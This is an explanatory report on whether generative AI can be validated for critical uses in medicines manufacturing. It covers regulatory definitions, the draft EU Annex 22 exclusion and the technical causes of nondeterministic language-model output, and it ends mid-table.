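# Validation and risk management of generative AI in safety-critical settings

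## What validation means in regulated industries, and how a generative model produces its output

In regulated industries, validation means producing documented evidence that a process or system will consistently meet predetermined requirements for its intended use. The intended use is the specific task, users, inputs and conditions that the approval covers. Companies that make medicines or medical devices need this evidence before they rely on a sterilising oven, a tablet press or software, and inspectors can ask to see it. Banking, aviation and nuclear power have comparable approval regimes.

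Generative AI models, which produce text, images or code in response to a prompt, are hard to fit into this practice because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, a property called nondeterminism. Some regulators and engineers conclude that validating such a model is impossible. Others propose continuous risk management instead, a repeated cycle of identifying hazards, estimating and reducing their risks, judging the risk that remains and watching for change. Anyone weighing the two positions needs to know fairly precisely what evidence validation requires and where in a generative model the variation arises.

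### What the definitions require

Much of the vocabulary of validation came to software from manufacturing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) gives the classic definition of process validation as documented evidence that provides "a high degree of assurance" that a particular process will consistently yield product that meets specifications fixed beforehand. Manufacturers need this evidence because they cannot rely on testing every item. Some tests destroy the item, as when a sterile vial is opened to check it, and others are too insensitive to catch every fault. The evidence therefore has to concern the process and cover units that are never tested.

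That definition requires a high degree of assurance, which is less than certainty. It also requires the process to meet its specification consistently, so two batches may differ as long as both stay within the permitted range. The 1987 guideline therefore calls for enough repeat runs, including some under worst-case conditions, to measure how much successive runs vary. Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), three consecutive batches are generally an acceptable minimum, though each manufacturer must justify its own number.

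The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) widened the definition of validation to include collecting and evaluating data from process design through commercial production, as scientific evidence that the process can keep delivering quality product. For manufacturing processes, the common view of validation as a single examination before launch has therefore been out of date since at least 2011.

The central American text on software validation is the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). The FDA wrote it for medical devices and the software used to make them, but considers its principles applicable to any software. The guidance defines software validation as confirmation, through examination and objective evidence, that the specifications fit users' needs and intended uses and that the software can consistently fulfil its requirements. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals,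 reported that the FDA has since replaced the section on production and quality-system software with newer guidance that scales the effort to the risk.

In Europe, the good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines factories cover software in the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011). Under these rules, companies should validate applications and qualify the infrastructure they run on, but the glossary does not define validation. A draft revision from July 2025, *Annex 11* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their standards, defines validation as proving that a process leads to the expected results. For a computerised system, this means demonstrating that it is fit for purpose. This work is usually called computerised system validation, and in practice it consists mostly of testing written requirements against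 expected results.

Verification is narrower than validation. In the FDA's 2002 usage, verification shows that the output of one phase of development meets the requirements set for that phase, such as that the code matches the design. Validation also covers whether the requirements were right for the job. The FDA acknowledged that software engineers often use the two words interchangeably.

Qualification is evidence that a person, a piece of equipment or an environment is fit for a defined task. Under Annex 15, a manufacturer qualifies an oven by checking its design and installation, then its operation at the upper and lower limits, then its performance with production materials or a proven substitute. The manufacturer validates the sterilisation process that runs in the oven only after qualifying the oven itself.

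"Validation" has a different meaning in machine learning, which causes confusion in the current debate. Developers usually divide their data into three portions. They fit the model to the training dataset, use the "validation dataset" to compare versions and adjust the training, and keep a test dataset aside for a final estimate of performance. The glossary of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI that would keep generative models out of critical uses in medicines manufacturing, follows this convention. A developer can therefore truthfully report having validated a model after only tuning it, while a GMP inspector would find no validation. The final test, on data not used to build the model, is closest to what the inspector means by validation. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) warned the regulators of this confusion in its comments on the draft and suggested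 "evaluation of the model against the validation data set" as a replacement term. It raised the same complaint about "test data", since "test" in a medicines factory usually suggests a formal, regulated procedure.

### A small program, tested and approved

Suppose a company makes tablets whose active ingredient must lie between 95.0 and 105.0 percent of the amount on the label. A laboratory measures each batch, and a small program compares the result with the limits. If the result lies within them, the program marks the batch eligible for release; otherwise it puts the batch on hold. (In the EU a person takes the final step, because under Annex 11 the system should allow only a Qualified Person, the professional responsible for certifying batches, to certify the release.)

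The company first writes the requirement that the program shall mark a batch eligible only if the result is at least 95.0 and at most 105.0, and shall hold it in every other case. It then writes a test script, which gives the inputs and the expected result of each step before anyone runs the program. A tester who sees the output first can talk herself into accepting it, and the FDA describes the expected result as the detail that "permits objective evaluation of the actual test result". The company also sets its acceptance criteria, the performance levels the system must reach for approval, which in this case require every row to match.

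| Result entered (%) | Expected result | First run | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.9 | Hold | Hold: pass | Hold: pass |
| 95.0 | Eligible | Hold: **fail** | Eligible: pass |
| 100.0 | Eligible | Eligible: pass | Eligible: pass |
| 105.0 | Eligible | Eligible: pass | Eligible: pass |
| 105.1 | Hold | Hold: pass | Hold: pass |
| (blank) | Hold, with error message | Hold, with error message: pass | Hold, with error message: pass |

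The second row fails because the programmer typed "greater than" where the requirement says "at least". Testing only at 100.0 would have missed the mistake, which is why Annex 11 and the FDA guidance direct testers towards limits and faulty inputs. The company records the failure as a deviation, corrects the code, reruns all six rows and signs the report. Each row must also trace back to a written requirement, or the test does not count under the draft revision of Annex 11.

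Six passes verify the program against its requirement, but the requirement may be wrong. Suppose the laboratory reports results to two decimal places, and the company's procedure is to round them to one before comparing. A result of 94.96 then becomes 95.0, and the batch should go forward. The program compares the unrounded figure and holds the batch, as specified. Finding this kind of error takes validation in the full sense, in which someone checks the requirement against how the laboratory works.

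Testers don't run the 95.0 row a hundred times, because the same instructions applied to the same value give the same result. The FDA observed in 2002 that software does not wear out and that manufacturers can easily make thousands of copies that work exactly like the original. A pass at one site is therefore good evidence that the software will pass later at another. *AI in GMP*, by the consultancy EY, describes getting the same output from the same input as the basis of standard computerised system validation.

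Tests at 95.0 and 100.0 also let testers infer how the program will handle 97.3, a value that no one entered. This inference depends on the structure of the code. With one comparison at each limit, every value between the limits follows the same path, so a few well-chosen tests can represent all of them. Testing provides less assurance for larger programs. The FDA acknowledged that only the simplest software can be tested exhaustively, that a defect on a rarely used path can stay hidden until long after release, and that clean results may only mean the testing was superficial. A conventional program can even fail a test it previously passed, if its behaviour depends on the clock, network timing or data left in memory. Passing a test therefore does not prove that conventional software is correct, but together with code inspection and a controlled development process, it supports what the FDA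 calls a "level of confidence".

That confidence applies only to the program the company tested. If the company later tightens the lower limit to 97.0, only one number changes, but someone must work out what else the change could affect and rerun the tests that passed before. Change control is the procedure that requires this, and under the draft Annex 11 it also covers the hardware, the configuration and the operating system. The FDA's insistence on this reflects its experience with recalls. The agency attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and in 192 of those 242, a change made after the product was first distributed had introduced the defect.

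A system is in a validated state as long as its validation evidence still applies to the system in use. Companies confirm this through periodic reviews of changes, incidents and performance. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, calls the validated state a claim about continuity, meaning that a company can learn something about tomorrow's system from yesterday's tests because that system is sufficiently connected to the one it tested. This claim is easy to support for the release program because its rule is written out in full and anyone can compare today's copy with the approved one.

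### How a language model turns a prompt into text

A large language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on written rules of that sort. To train the model, developers run it on huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. They then train it further to favour answers that people or automatic graders rate as good.

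In use, the system first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The network takes the whole sequence, performs a long series of multiplications and additions with its parameters, and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

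$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature, which the operator of the system chooses. Take a model drafting a report on a factory fault, with the text so far reading "The tablet press stopped because of a fault in the". Suppose that only three continuations have scores worth counting, and that these are 3, 2 and 1.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
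|---|---|---|---|---|
| motor | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| feeder | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| sensor | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out, but the ranking stays the same. These percentages describe how well each token continues the text, given the patterns the model learned in training, not how likely each part of the press is to have broken.

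The system still has to select one token. The simplest method, called greedy decoding or temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, here "motor". Most chatbots sample instead. At $T = 1$, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "motor" if the number is below 0.665, "feeder" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "sensor" if it is higher. Many systems first discard the least probable tokens to reduce the chance of a nonsensical output. Drapeau cites sampling to explain why the same question can produce two different answers. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small numerical differences in the computation can still change the output.

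The system then adds the selected token to the text and repeats the entire calculation for the next one, until it selects a special token that ends the answer. Early selections therefore affect the rest of the answer. Once "feeder" is in the sentence, words about blockages and powder flow become more probable, and the finished report may recommend a different repair. Over a long answer, even small chances of departing from the most probable token add up. If that token had a 99 percent probability at each of 200 steps, sampling would select it every time in only about 13 percent of answers, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Many departures would be harmless, such as "halted" for "stopped". Others could change the recommended repair, as the choice between "motor" and "feeder" can, and the sampling step does not distinguish between the two kinds.

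### Frozen models and models that learn in use

None of these steps alters the parameters. A model whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use is a frozen model, which the draft Annex 22 also calls static. A chatbot can look as though it is learning during a conversation because the system includes the earlier messages in the next prompt. Some products also add stored notes about the user or fetched documents to the prompt. These methods change only the input. A model that the draft calls dynamic updates its parameters from new data while it is in use, so it may come to differ from the version the company tested.

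Freezing a model's parameters does not by itself make its output repeatable, but discussions of AI in medicines manufacturing sometimes treat the two properties as one. EY's description of machine learning models in general as probabilistic, with identical inputs able to give slightly different outputs, is too broad. For example, a frozen model that inspects photographs of vials for cracks may compute a 97 percent probability of a defect, but if the software rejects every vial above 90 percent, the same photograph leads to the same rejection each time. The PIC/S draft has separate conditions for whether the parameters change and whether identical inputs give identical outputs.

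A frozen language model that samples its answers meets the first condition but not the second. With the prompt and settings fixed, the probabilities of the first token and of every possible complete answer stay the same from run to run, apart from those small numerical effects, but the sampled answer varies. A tester who enters a prompt once and records a pass because the reply matches the expected result has therefore checked only one sample.

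## The argument that a generative model cannot be validated

If one pass is only one sample, a validation team may well ask what any number of passes is worth. Many practitioners conclude that testing cannot settle the matter and that a generative model is therefore beyond validation. They usually put this in a sentence or two and skip some of the steps. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. To validate a system, a company must show that it will go on performing as it did when tested.
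2. For software, the company shows this by demonstrating that identical inputs give identical outputs.
3. A generative model may give different outputs for identical inputs.
4. A passed test of a generative model is therefore not evidence about its next run, so the company cannot validate the model.
5. Critical functions require validated systems.

Premise 1 follows from the definitions of validation, which all concern consistent performance and therefore cover more than the test itself. Premise 5 comes from Annex 11 of the GMP rules, which already directs companies to validate their applications. EY's account of conventional practice is a typical statement of premise 2. A conference talk abstract on Sessionize, a website where speakers list their talks, combines premises 2 to 4. According to the abstract, validation has traditionally tested whether a system calculates correctly every time,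 and for a language model this question "has no answer" because the output is never exactly the same twice. The claim that output never repeats is too strong, since a model asked for a one-word answer will often give the same one again, but the argument only requires that the output can vary.

The argument's weak point is premise 2. EY and the talk's author say that software teams have habitually relied on repeatable outputs, but step 4 follows only if nothing else could show that software will go on performing. If some other kind of evidence could show this, a company could accept that generative models vary and still validate one.

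Step 4 also goes too far in calling a passed test no evidence at all, when it is weak evidence. A model that answers a certain prompt wrongly one time in ten will pass a single test nine times in ten, so the pass hardly distinguishes it from a model that is wrong one time in a thousand. With the tablet release program, by contrast, one pass at 95.0 established what the unchanged program would always do at 95.0.

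A regulator who accepts all five steps can either keep premise 5 and exclude generative models from critical functions, or give up premise 5 and admit them on some basis other than validation, usually continuous risk management. The talk abstract leans towards the second option, proposing that companies stop trying to verify the algorithm and validate the controls around it instead. An early 2026 article in ISPE's magazine likewise accepts that identical inputs may yield different outputs, and proposes layers of risk controls. Supporters of either option can accept that the model itself cannot be validated. Anyone who thinks it can be has to find a fault earlier in the argument.

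### The exclusion in draft Annex 22

The clearest official case for exclusion is the draft Annex 22 of July 2025. Inspectors from a working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates medicines regulation in the EU, wrote it in cooperation with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The FDA and its British counterpart were observers, Drapeau reports. The draft is only six pages long, but IFPMA, an international association of pharmaceutical companies, points out in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. Manufacturers that export to the EU must meet EU GMP even if their own countries don't adopt the annex.

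The draft applies to critical GMP applications, meaning uses in medicines manufacturing with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Its scope section excludes dynamic models, which continue to learn in use, from these applications. It also excludes models with "a probabilistic output", meaning models that "might not provide identical outputs" when given identical inputs. The next paragraph begins "Following the above" and concludes that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications either.

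The published text gives almost no reasoning beyond those three opening words. The drafters present the exclusion as a consequence of the conditions on learning and repeatability. Since a language model can be frozen so that it stops learning, the exclusion must rest mainly on repeatability. The drafters do not explain why a model in a critical application must give identical outputs. In the numbered argument, they state premise 3, rely on premise 5 and take premise 2 for granted.

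The draft's wording has two odd effects. It excludes any model that "might not" repeat itself, however small the variation, so a model that occasionally replaces "halted" with "stopped" is excluded along with one that reverses a batch decision. It also excludes generative AI by name, so a language model set up to repeat itself exactly would be excluded even though it met the stated condition. Whether operators can set up a model that way depends on the technical details of how it runs.

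The draft allows generative models for non-critical work if qualified and trained staff take responsibility for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use. The drafters call this human-in-the-loop. It is a form of human review, in which a qualified person checks a model's output before it takes effect.

### What the draft requires of the models it permits

The rest of the draft concerns frozen models with repeatable outputs, such as the one that inspects photographs of vials for cracks. Nobody wrote that model's rule by hand, so its approval can't rest on reading the code. The clauses therefore show what evidence inspectors would accept for a model whose workings are largely opaque.

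A process specialist first takes responsibility for a description of the intended use, which covers common and rare variations in the input and, where it matters, divides them into subgroups such as type of defect or factory site. The specialist then sets the acceptance criteria before testing begins. For the vial model, these might be a minimum sensitivity (the share of cracked vials it rejects) and a minimum specificity (the share of sound vials it accepts). Under clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", the criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 92 percent of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 92 percent. The company therefore needs to know its inspectors' detection rate, but in Drapeau's experience most organisations have never measured theirs. ISPE (2025) wanted to limit the comparison to cases where it can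 be made directly, because introducing AI can change a process so much that nothing comparable is left.

Section 6 calls for keeping the test data separate from development, since a model tested on photographs from its own training may simply have memorised them. The company can collect the test data after training has finished, or set them aside beforehand under access controls, logging who opens them and keeping no copies elsewhere. Staff who have had access to the test data should not train the same model. Where a small organisation can't avoid this, they may train it only when paired with a colleague who has not had access.

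Drapeau says this independence cannot be proved for a language model that another company trained on a large collection of web text, because the user cannot inspect the collection. He is right about old documents, but the draft also permits test data gathered after training. Investigation reports that a factory writes after the developer has frozen the model cannot have been in its training data. Drapeau notes that the training data might still contain near-copies of these reports. The factory would also need new cases whenever the developer retrained the model. The requirement is therefore hard to meet for a language model, but not impossible.

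Section 9 covers confidence. The vial model computes a probability that the vial is defective, and the system logs the score for each decision. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model mark the vial "undecided". For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the probability of each token, but Drapeau observes that a model can produce fluent, high-probability text that is entirely wrong, with no internal signal to trigger the "undecided" flag. He has a similar doubt about section 8, which requires the company to record the input features that led to a decision, for instance with a heat map over the photograph. A language model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation behind the answer.

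Under section 10, the company places the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control before use. Staff must assess every change, including changes to the physical objects the model inspects, and fully justify any decision not to retest. They must also look for unauthorised changes, track the model's performance and check whether incoming data still resemble the data the model was approved for. A manufacturer that uses a language model on a vendor's servers may be unable to do some of this, because the vendor can change the model when it chooses. Drapeau calls a change-control trigger "a hope" if the manufacturer cannot observe it.

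Together, these clauses are hard to reconcile with premise 2. The drafters ask for a test set large enough to calculate performance with "adequate statistical confidence", which means judging the model from a sample. A sample is necessary because no two photographs of vials are exactly alike, so a model's fixed answer to one does not establish its answer to another. With repeatable outputs, a tester needs to run each photograph only once, and an investigator can later rerun a disputed decision. But the evidence that the model will continue to perform comes from the size and variety of the sample. The drafters already accept such evidence for the models they permit, and they do not explain why it could never be enough for a model whose answers also vary from run to run.

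### Less testing in exchange for human review

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that only supply input to a human decision. If the company has reduced its testing of such a model, the description of the intended use should include the operator's responsibility. The company should then monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested.

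In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari interprets these clauses as allowing a company to test the model less if it documents and monitors the reviewer as part of the process. He thinks monitoring the reviewer is the harder part, because teams are used to testing software but have seldom had to prove that someone's reviews are consistent.

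In one of his own cases, a European client used an AI tool that read deviation reports and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved the proposals one by one, and each looked reasonable. When the team compared a few months of results by site, they found that deviations from one site had always been classed as medium or low. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the model gave them low scores, including some for events that should have been high risk. The error was consistent, so requiring identical outputs would not have caught it. Separate tests for each site, or the monitoring of incoming data described in section 10, might have caught it.

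Under the draft, a company may use human review in critical applications to make up for limited testing of a model with repeatable outputs, but no amount of review can make up for the varying outputs of a generative model. This is hard to reconcile with the rule for non-critical work, which relies on human review to deal with generative models. The drafters may have judged that reviewers miss too many errors for critical work, but the published text does not contain that reasoning.

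### The consultation and the EMA workshop

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026). At that meeting, in February 2026, industry associations pressed for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI even in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet and would pass the request on. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* calls opposition to categorical bans on particular technologies one of the consultation's most significant themes. Because the comments came largely from an industry that stands to gain from looser rules, their number indicates how much the exclusion matters to manufacturers but is not evidence that it is wrong.

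ISPE's comments are more useful because they contain arguments. ISPE mainly objects that the draft sorts applications into critical and non-critical, although the drafters name risk management as a guiding principle. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and both come in degrees. ISPE cites Q9, the guideline on quality risk management from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which medicines regulators and industry agree on common standards. But the sentence it quotes is about how formal risk management should be, which is a slightly different matter. A companion ICH document supports the objection better because it sorts models into three levels by their impact on product quality.

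A regulator could justify a flat prohibition with a risk assessment if the possible harm were severe and no known control reduced it enough. The draft contains no such assessment. As ISPE objects, it also leaves "critical" without a usable boundary, because it does not explain what counts as a "direct" impact. Suppose a language model finds and summarises old deviation reports for an investigator, who then decides what caused a new fault. One company could call the tool's effect on product quality indirect, while a more cautious one could treat the tool as critical and drop it. ISPE expects the uncertainty to push companies towards caution, and it asked EMA to work with the FDA on a common framework with graduated levels of risk.

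EMA has since moved some way towards the critics. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said the drafting group's main task was to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how it affects product quality and patient safety, and how companies could reduce the risks. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence. Experts presented in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group was to review their contributions in a closed session on the second.

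The questions EMA published beforehand in *Good manufacturing practice* go well beyond whether to lift the exclusion. Many concern guardrails, automatic checks around a model that block, correct or escalate unacceptable inputs or outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can stop fabricated data and incorrect recommendations, what evidence would justify trusting them, and how they could stay effective while the underlying model changes. It also asked how much human oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place, and what happens when they run on infrastructure outside the manufacturer's control.

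Two of the questions bear directly on the numbered argument. EMA asked what the "validation paradigm" for adaptive models should be, which leaves open the possibility that there is one. It also asked whether, for some classes of critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If so, models would still be excluded from those uses, but because of what the decision involves rather than a general property of the model.

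Drapeau infers from the event that EMA is seriously reconsidering, since regulators would be unlikely to spend two days on guardrails for a technology they had already decided to refuse. He presents this as his own reading, and EMA has committed only to considering the matter. The open session also leaned heavily towards industry and professional associations. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from one of these associations for each of the six topics.

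Bhandari confirmed on 4 November that the annex was still a consultation draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. In February EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting in June put publication in early 2027. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan calls for them to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA also expected the workshop to produce a report with the experts' input, but does not appear to have published one. For now, the exclusion of July 2025 is the only published European text on the question, and it is not in force.

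### Which premise each objection attacks

The most common objection is to premise 2, that software can be validated because it gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice*, starts from the draft's sentence on identical inputs and asks whether the industry is holding AI to the standard it applies to people. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes the same point with visual inspection, a variable process that validation teams already handle. Drapeau adds laboratory assays that use living cells, which companies validate even though the assays naturally vary. If these comparisons hold, validation never depended on identical outputs, which are a convenience of conventional software. Whether they hold depends on how companies keep assays and inspectors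 within limits, and on whether a language model's errors can be bounded in a similar way.

ISPE's proposal for new metrics also challenges premise 2, because it would replace repeatability with measured performance. The suggested metrics include the relevance and logical coherence of the output, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Relevance and coherence would not reassure an inspector much, since a wrong explanation of why a tablet press stopped can be both relevant and coherent. The Brier score does measure accuracy, but only for outputs that come with a probability and have a verifiable answer.

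ISPE's criticism of the critical/non-critical split challenges premise 5, that critical functions require validated systems. If risk comes in degrees, the evidence a company must produce should vary with it, and a single line between critical and non-critical puts the same demand on very different uses. IFPMA takes a similar position when it recommends Q9 as the foundation for AI in manufacturing. This objection does not depend on either organisation showing that generative models can be validated in the conventional sense.

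Some people who recommend risk management still require validation, however. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, a director of engineering validation at Pfizer, argues that risk management has to extend well beyond the initial validation. His process for bringing a system into routine use still includes acceptance criteria, tests on representative records and change control, with a qualified person making the final decision. He therefore does not challenge premise 5.

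Drapeau's own solution depends on what "system" means in premise 5. He can grant that nobody will validate a language model in isolation, because he thinks approval should cover a specific person using a specific version of a system for a specific task. He compares this to the test in which operators fill vials with a nutrient medium instead of the medicine, to show that staff, equipment and room together can keep a product sterile. The combination passes or fails as a whole. On this view, step 4 may be true of the model without preventing approval, since premise 5 applies to the workflow.

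His proposal still faces a problem with premise 1, the requirement that performance must continue, because a new version of the model needs a fresh assessment. Drapeau is less troubled by varying outputs themselves than by their combination with training data that users cannot inspect, unreliable signals of confidence and changes that a vendor controls. Defenders of the exclusion could use these concerns to build a stronger argument than the one in the draft. They could drop premises 2 and 3 and argue that a company cannot validate a model if it cannot tell whether tomorrow's version is the one it tested. That argument would apply to many models on vendors' servers, including ones with repeatable outputs, but not to a frozen copy on the company's own machines.

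Premise 3, that a generative model may answer the same prompt differently, is the least disputed. ISPE's magazine article treats it as inherent to language models, and the critics of premise 2 don't need to dispute it. But the draft's case against frozen language models depends on it. If an operator could make such a model always give the same answer to the same prompt, the stated reason for excluding it would no longer apply, even though its confidence scores would be no more trustworthy.

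## Why the same prompt gives different answers, and whether that can be prevented

Whoever runs the software behind a language model can make it give the same answer to the same prompt every time, though the model then runs somewhat slower. Customers who use a model on a vendor's servers usually have to rely on the vendor to do this. Answers vary for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: the software draws tokens at random, the arithmetic comes out slightly differently from run to run, and vendors change the service.

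The random draw is the easiest source of variation to control. Software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fixed both the seeds and the arithmetic, then replayed 512 answers from each of three models at temperature 1 while the server handled different sets of other requests. Every answer came back identical, which shows that a model can sample and still give repeatable answers.

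Customers of hosted models have less control. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's servers reject a temperature setting for the company's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, accepted a temperature setting for GPT-5.5 without an error, although that model does not support one. A validation team could therefore specify temperature zero in its protocol without the model ever running at that setting. A team that keeps the default settings may not know what they are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the defaults of five hosted models as unknown because the vendors do not disclose them.

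Vendors can also change which model answers a prompt. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, usually within a few minutes. In 101 of 1,200 sets of repeats, the model label differed between answers, so more than one model may have replied. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of a frozen model.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

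With greedy decoding, a frozen model should give the same answer every time. In practice, the scores it computes for possible next tokens differ slightly from run to run because computers round the numbers they calculate with.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, adds the second 4 and ends at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

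The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server collects requests from different users into a batch and processes them together on a chip with many cores. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals. This groups the numbers differently, so other users' requests can change the last digits of the scores behind someone's answer.

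*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the variation to this chain. It pointed out that the calculations in a running language model do not depend on which parallel core finishes first, although engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which cores can finish their work. A chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets the same result to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return exactly the same answers, but each customer controls only one request in the set.

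Most of these differences don't change the text. In the earlier example, "motor" had a probability of 66.5 percent and "feeder" 24.5 percent. No rounding error would reverse that order, but one could if the two probabilities were almost equal. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far token probabilities moved when they changed the other requests in the batch, using four models on chips from Nvidia and Huawei. The shifts were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. All four models showed this pattern, so a model that seldom has close alternatives, or whose answers are short, should give the same answer more often.

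As with sampling, one changed token can change everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly matched at all after the first difference.

Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in its own experiment, which gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but a string comparison would record the difference as a failure.

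Xin and colleagues had a server answer 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load, using greedy decoding and the standard software. With Qwen3-30B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the 33 changed answers.

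### The price of identical output

The remedy is to make the order of the additions independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they group the numbers in the same way however many requests arrive together. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

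Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on this approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second than its normal mode on large jobs. The loss reached 56 percent in a test with eleven simultaneous requests. Only one of them needed a repeatable answer, but the mode slowed all eleven.

Their own system, LLM-42, lets the operator choose for each request whether to guarantee the same answer every time. It generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates them in groups of fixed size so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch and continues from there. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, against 931 with no guarantee. Its speed advantage shrinks as more requests need the guarantee.

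Two systems from November 2026 reduce the slowdown from making a model repeat its answers exactly. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that fixes the shape of the batch without changing the arithmetic. It added 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the running time on vLLM, where batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that much of the variation arises because the software chooses between kernels according to load. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The tests used different models and machines, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the slowdown has clearly shrunk since 2025.

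A medicines factory may be able to tolerate even the slowdown from the older methods. A plant that summarises a few dozen deviation reports a day would barely notice a doubling of computing time, which a provider with millions of users cannot easily accept. The plant could even process one request at a time, so that requests are never batched together. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model gave identical results when the researchers ran it on their own chips without the usual optimisations for speed. The plant would need a model that it can download, but many of the best-known ones are available only on their vendors' servers.

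Detent guarantees matching outputs only for the same model, settings and installation, which matters for change control. If the company spreads the model over eight chips instead of four, or upgrades the serving software, the new installation's outputs may differ from the old one's, even if they are repeatable.

### How much hosted models vary in practice

Atil and colleagues tested five hosted models in February 2025 on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each model ten times on each set. No model produced identical text in every run, and on some tasks accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percent between the best and worst run. For GPT-4o, one of the stronger models at the time, agreement between runs depended heavily on the task and on what counted as the same. The middle columns give the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed.

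| Task | Same text | Same answer | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
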